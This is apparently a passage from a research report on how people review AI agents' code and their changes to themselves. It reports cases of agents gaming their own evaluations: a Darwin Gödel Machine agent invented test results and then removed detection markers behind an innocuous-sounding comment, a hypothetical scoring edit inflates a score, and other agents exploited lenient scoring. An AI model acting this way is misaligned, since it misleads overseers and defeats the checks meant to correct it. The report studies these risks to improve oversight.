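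Most reviewers say they are wary of AI-authored code. Besides reporting lower initial trust, 61.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones. 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change if they were still uncertain at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored change.

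Respondents also said they relied on different evidence for AI-authored changes. For these, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes. They also gave less weight to test coverage, which is sound given how little agents' own tests proved in the experiments described earlier. They gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code locally than they did for human-authored changes, and more of them would rewrite part of any difficult logic to verify it.

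These answers describe what people said they would do. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the AI label had no detectable effect on what people did. Each respondent also answered matched questions about the two kinds of author, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference.

Formal rules reflect the same caution. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects they examined on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI and 74% required human involvement, a requirement that a quick approval may satisfy as well as a careful one.

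Developers' accounts of their daily work are less reassuring. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. They asked some survey respondents how reviewing had changed since their colleagues began writing code with AI.

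| | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read trusted colleagues' code less rigorously, but now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. This reviewer could no longer use a colleague's record to judge how much checking a change needed, because it was unclear how much of the work was the colleague's own. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. However, the company sells AI coding tools, which if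 anything would give it a reason to play down such complaints.

The same developers were positive about using AI to help them review, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% saying it had made them worse. But several earlier experiments found that reviewers' feeling that they have reviewed well is weak evidence that they have. Most developers (89%) said they checked whether an AI's comments were valid or relevant. Those who used AI for reviewing were slightly more likely than others to struggle with the number of pull requests, perhaps because the people with the longest queues had turned to AI for help.

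Agarwal and colleagues drew on a wider range of views, using language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review. In the theory they built from these, AI-written code tends to look clean and professional, which makes people read it less closely. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another that senior developers were approving code that looked idiomatic but contained subtle bugs. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that a sceptical reviewer can resist this effect by reading more closely, and that a heavy workload makes everyone read less closely.

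Agarwal and colleagues present these as claims for others to test. Their sources include companies that sell review tools, and some writers may have used AI to write their posts. Still, the claim about polish agrees with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model for human approval made its faulty programs harder to reject.

### How distrust and quick approval can coexist

A developer can sincerely say in a survey that they trust agents less than people and then approve an agent's patch in two minutes, partly because their attention is limited. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after AI-authored code increased sharply, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If that reviewer can manage only a few thorough reviews, they may choose the changes they distrust most, but they still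 won't have time to review the rest as carefully.

A promise to block a change when in doubt also applies only if the reviewer has a doubt. If the reviewer of the invoice fix never thinks of customers behind the server, they have no doubt to act on. A description such as "Fixes the missing invoice. All tests pass" may prevent the doubt from arising, and the reviewer will then approve the change without breaking their own rule. Reviewers can therefore approve many changes by mistake even under a strict policy on unresolved doubts.

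Averages also hide differences between people. Even in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, more than half of the respondents did not choose to block an AI-authored change when uncertain. Among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The people who fill in surveys about distrust may not be the ones who approve most of the code.

Quick approval can be reasonable when an agent has a good record on similar tasks. A high approval rate is evidence of deference only if the reviewer would also have approved the agent's bad patches, and the records seldom show which patches were bad.

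### Why an agent's confidence stays hidden

Descriptions seem to matter in real projects. Watanabe and colleagues found that features of agents' descriptions were associated with how reviewers engaged and whether projects merged the change. Duma and colleagues cite research by Pirouzkhah and colleagues in which pull requests that stated what feedback the author wanted drew more engagement and were more likely to succeed. But as with the inconsistent descriptions mentioned earlier, better descriptions may simply accompany better code.

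An agent's confidence is even harder to study this way because it varies so little. If nearly every agent reports success on nearly every pull request, there are few hedged descriptions to compare with the confident ones, and those few are probably for unusual tasks. The surveys don't help here because they covered AI authorship, workload and evidence, but not how sure the agent sounded.

Good descriptions may also be becoming a less reliable sign that the person submitting a change understands it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said that descriptions now lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. Yet 42% said they spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often than before, and 25% said less often. Developers used to have to understand a change to describe it clearly, but an agent can now write the description for someone who understands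 very little of the change.

A company could measure how much confident wording matters by running a trial like Meta's. It could add a true statement, such as "nobody has confirmed that this fixes the bug", to a random half of the pull requests its agents already produce. Reviewers would work as usual, under their normal deadlines. If one patch in ten were incorrect, the company would need about 7,000 pull requests to get the 700 verdicts on incorrect patches that the experiment described earlier requires. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged that many pull requests a month.

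Finding out which patches were incorrect would be the expensive part, because rejected code is never used and its faults don't show up. The company would have to pay someone to test the patches thoroughly without seeing the agent's description or the first reviewer's verdict.

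## Reviewing changes an agent makes to itself

A tester can check the invoice fix by running the billing program for a customer in each time zone. A change that an agent makes to itself is harder to test, because the tester needs to know how the agent will behave on later tasks, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

### Four kinds of self-modification

An agent can change its harness, the software around its language model. The model only produces text, so it needs the harness to give it instructions, run its commands and keep track of its work. According to *Self-Harness* (2026), a harness may include system prompts, tools, verification rules and procedures for recovering from failure. For example, an agent whose editing tool can only overwrite whole files might write a new tool that replaces a single passage.

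An agent can also change its standing instructions or memory, the text it reads at the start of later tasks. After the invoice fix, it might add the note "Always compare dates in the customer's time zone." The note is easy to understand, but the agent would also follow it when working on a payroll program that is supposed to use the server's time.

Changes to training data or training code affect the model itself. An agent might delete training examples it considers poor, or rewrite the training program to run faster. Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases a small version of the second task. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. People set the checks in advance,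 so nobody has to rely on Claude's claim that the faster code still works.

An agent can also work on its successor by writing code, running experiments or choosing tests for it. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This was ordinary debugging, but some of those jobs were presumably part of building later models.

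### Why these changes are harder to judge

A self-modification can do what the agent claims and still be a bad idea. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an automatic system that replayed cases to decide whether to keep an agent's updates to its own behaviour. Of the 383 updates it rejected based on these replays, 211 helped with the failure that prompted them but made other protected behaviour worse. A reviewer who checked only whether each update helped with the original failure would have approved all 211.

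The system checked at most two protected cases per round, so it may well have missed other damage. Performance also declined as the agent accumulated rules that had each passed the checks, so a reviewer could make a reasonable decision about every update and still end up with a worse agent.

Some agents run on the harness they are editing. Every edit then changes how the agent makes later edits, as *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) points out. A faulty edit could make the agent's next proposals worse, and perhaps also the explanations that reviewers read. Developers can let an agent edit only the part of the harness that carries out tasks, a restriction that *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) says keeps the search for improvements predictable.

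When an agent vouches for a change to itself, it is predicting its own behaviour ("with this note, I will handle time zones correctly") rather than making a claim about code that already exists ("this fixes the bug"). A reviewer can't check that prediction by reading the note. Agents are already overconfident about finished patches, and there is little reason to expect them to be better at predicting their own behaviour.

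A record of an agent's past predictions and their results would help a reviewer judge how much to trust its next prediction. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), an agent predicts how each proposed change to its code will score on an evaluation, then uses the recorded predictions and results to revise how it predicts. Such a record would help a reviewer only with predictions about behaviour that the evaluation measures.

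### A product feature and a scoring script

An agent may also have written or altered the test used to judge its change. This happens with ordinary patches too, but it does more damage when the test measures the agent itself.

The invoice fix can be compared with a hypothetical edit to the script that scores the agent on 100 practice tasks. The script counts a task as failed if the agent runs out of time. The agent proposes leaving those tasks out of the score and writes, "Stops slow servers from distorting the results." The edit is two lines long and the reason is sensible, so a reviewer approves it. The agent then proposes another change, which happens to make the agent slower and slightly worse.

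| | Current agent | Slower agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 40 | 36 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 20 | 40 |
| Tasks finished with a wrong answer | 40 | 24 |
| Score under the old rule | 40% | 36% |
| Score under the new rule | 50% | 60% |

The reviewer would see the slower agent's score fall under the old rule and reject it, but the new rule raises the score by ten points. The reviewer could examine this second change carefully and still approve it, because the mistake was approving the new rule. A customer will eventually complain if the invoice fix is wrong, but customers don't see the scoring script, so they won't report an error in it.

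*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that when the measure of success changes, a higher score can reflect that change as well as a change in the agent. The remedy is to score both agents by the same measure, but in this example that works only if the reviewer keeps the old one.

The self-modification prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) forbids the agent to modify tests or the software that runs the evaluation. But an agent might still disobey, as an earlier system did.

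### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program. It was named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it used tests instead of proofs. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it produce a modified copy of itself, and tested the copy on coding tasks. Copies that could still edit code joined the archive.

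The agent could change its own Python code, including its tools and working methods, but not the underlying language model or the process that chose agents and maintained the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. When the researchers switched to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

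The Polyglot gain looked larger during the run, when the researchers tested agents on only 50 tasks and saw a rise from 14.0% to 38.0%. The best of many agents on a small test is often partly lucky, which probably explains some of the difference. Reviewers should therefore expect the reported gain from a self-modification to be too high even if the agent has not tampered with anything.

In a separate run, an agent did tamper with the evaluation. The model had sometimes written out a command and made up the result without running it, in one case reporting six passing tests. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated these invented results as real and concluded that its changes had passed.

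Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this problem. They added markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was probably imitating a tool call. They hid the code that checked for this and told the agent not to change the markers. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the check no longer worked.

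The agent's comment in the code read "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is accurate and sounds like routine tidying. A reviewer who did not know the markers' purpose would have had little reason to object, and the perfect score would have seemed to confirm that the change worked. A reviewer who knew about the instruction would only have needed to notice the deleted lines.

People found the problem by looking back through the changes, which Sakana AI credits to the system's traceable record of every modification. Hiding the checking code had also helped, since the researchers saw more of this gaming when they left the code visible.

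The system evaluated the modifications automatically. People supervised the experiments and reviewed the modifications, but nobody approved them in advance. The case therefore shows what a reviewer may have to catch, but it is not evidence that reviewers defer to such agents.

A reviewer would also have had to note who wrote the account they were reading. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which reanalyses logs from the main experiments, explains that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a failed task and proposed an improvement, which a coding agent then implemented. o1 wrote the proposal, which described what the change was meant to do, before the code existed.

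### Human approval in later systems

Many later systems also rely on tests. *Self-Harness* keeps an edit only if it improves performance without measurable harm on tasks held back for checking. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is no obvious point for a person to approve the changes.

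*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that holds back any self-modification with an unusually large gain until someone has reviewed it. New evaluators also have no effect until a person approves them, unless the agent is in its autonomous mode. It makes sense to be suspicious of large gains after the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score, but a reviewer who sees only a confident description and an impressive number could easily trust the change more because of them.

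Agents in this system exploited lenient scoring four times. They disclosed this twice, once in a notebook and once when asked about risks for the review. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that reviewers may learn more by asking an agent what could be wrong with a change than by asking how confident it is.

*Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026) describes a materials-design agent that needs two human decisions to change its own skills or procedures. A person first approves a limited trial. After the trial, the agent returns to its old method and reports the results, and a person decides whether to adopt the change, reject it or ask for more data. The second decision can be based on results rather than a prediction. But the agent reports on its own trial, and a person who approved the trial may be reluctant to reject the change. The paper reports no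 measured gain from this review process.

AI reviewers can take over some of the work from people. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a system in which language models review an agent's changes to its own core, and acknowledges that the models can share the agent's blind spots. A person who sees that several AI reviewers have approved a change may therefore be seeing the same mistake repeated.

### What developers report about their own reviews

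The companies that build the largest models have published some figures on AI-written code and research, nearly all self-reported. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The 80% covers Anthropic's whole codebase, so much of that code may be unrelated to training or testing models.

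Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company attributes those bugs to its engineers, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Anthropic gives no figures for how often its human reviewers reject Claude's changes or miss faults in them.

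One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If this is common, some people may be approving work they only half understand and not realizing it until the work fails.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The definition doesn't specify how closely the person checks. Anthropic also said that its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach people. Individual code changes may also get human review, but these figures don't show how many do.

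OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more evidence that people do intervene. It reports that people stepped in at least once during over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. However, an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and a count of interventions can't include errors nobody noticed. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday, so people had a lot to supervise.

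Outsiders have had little chance to check such accounts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. With that access, evaluators could compare what reviewers approved with what later went wrong.

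### What could carry over from ordinary code

No published experiment appears to have tested how people review an agent's changes to itself. Some findings about reviewing ordinary code could still apply.

Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when code was complex. This probably holds for harness and training code too, unless the specialists who review it find its errors much easier to see. People also tend to treat a plain statement as a confident one, and there is no clear reason to expect otherwise when they review self-modifications.

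People in the advice experiments became more sceptical of an unreliable AI only when they learned the right answers. Reviewers of self-modifications will often have to learn from evaluation scores instead. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 proposed modifications are real improvements. If the score rises after 16 of those and, by luck, after 16 of the other 80, half of the modifications with a higher score are real improvements. If the agent can influence the scoring, so that the score rises after 40 of the other 80, the share falls to 16 out of 56, or 29%. A reviewer who still assumed that the share was half would be relying on the score too much, even though the agent wrote no more confidently than before.

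Judging a change before reading the agent's account of it works only if the reviewer can form a useful opinion alone. That is easier for four lines of billing code than for a new standing instruction, whose effects may be impossible to predict from reading it. Before reading the agent's account, the reviewer could instead list the behaviour that must not change and have someone test it, although nobody seems to have tried this.

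Expertise may protect reviewers less here than in medicine. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but they worked in an established field with a standard scale for judging images. Few people can have comparable experience of judging self-modifications.

Reviewers may also take more care when they know a change is critical, as the veterinary radiologists may have done with urgent findings. But that would help only if they could recognise a critical change, and the edit that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's check looked like a formatting change.
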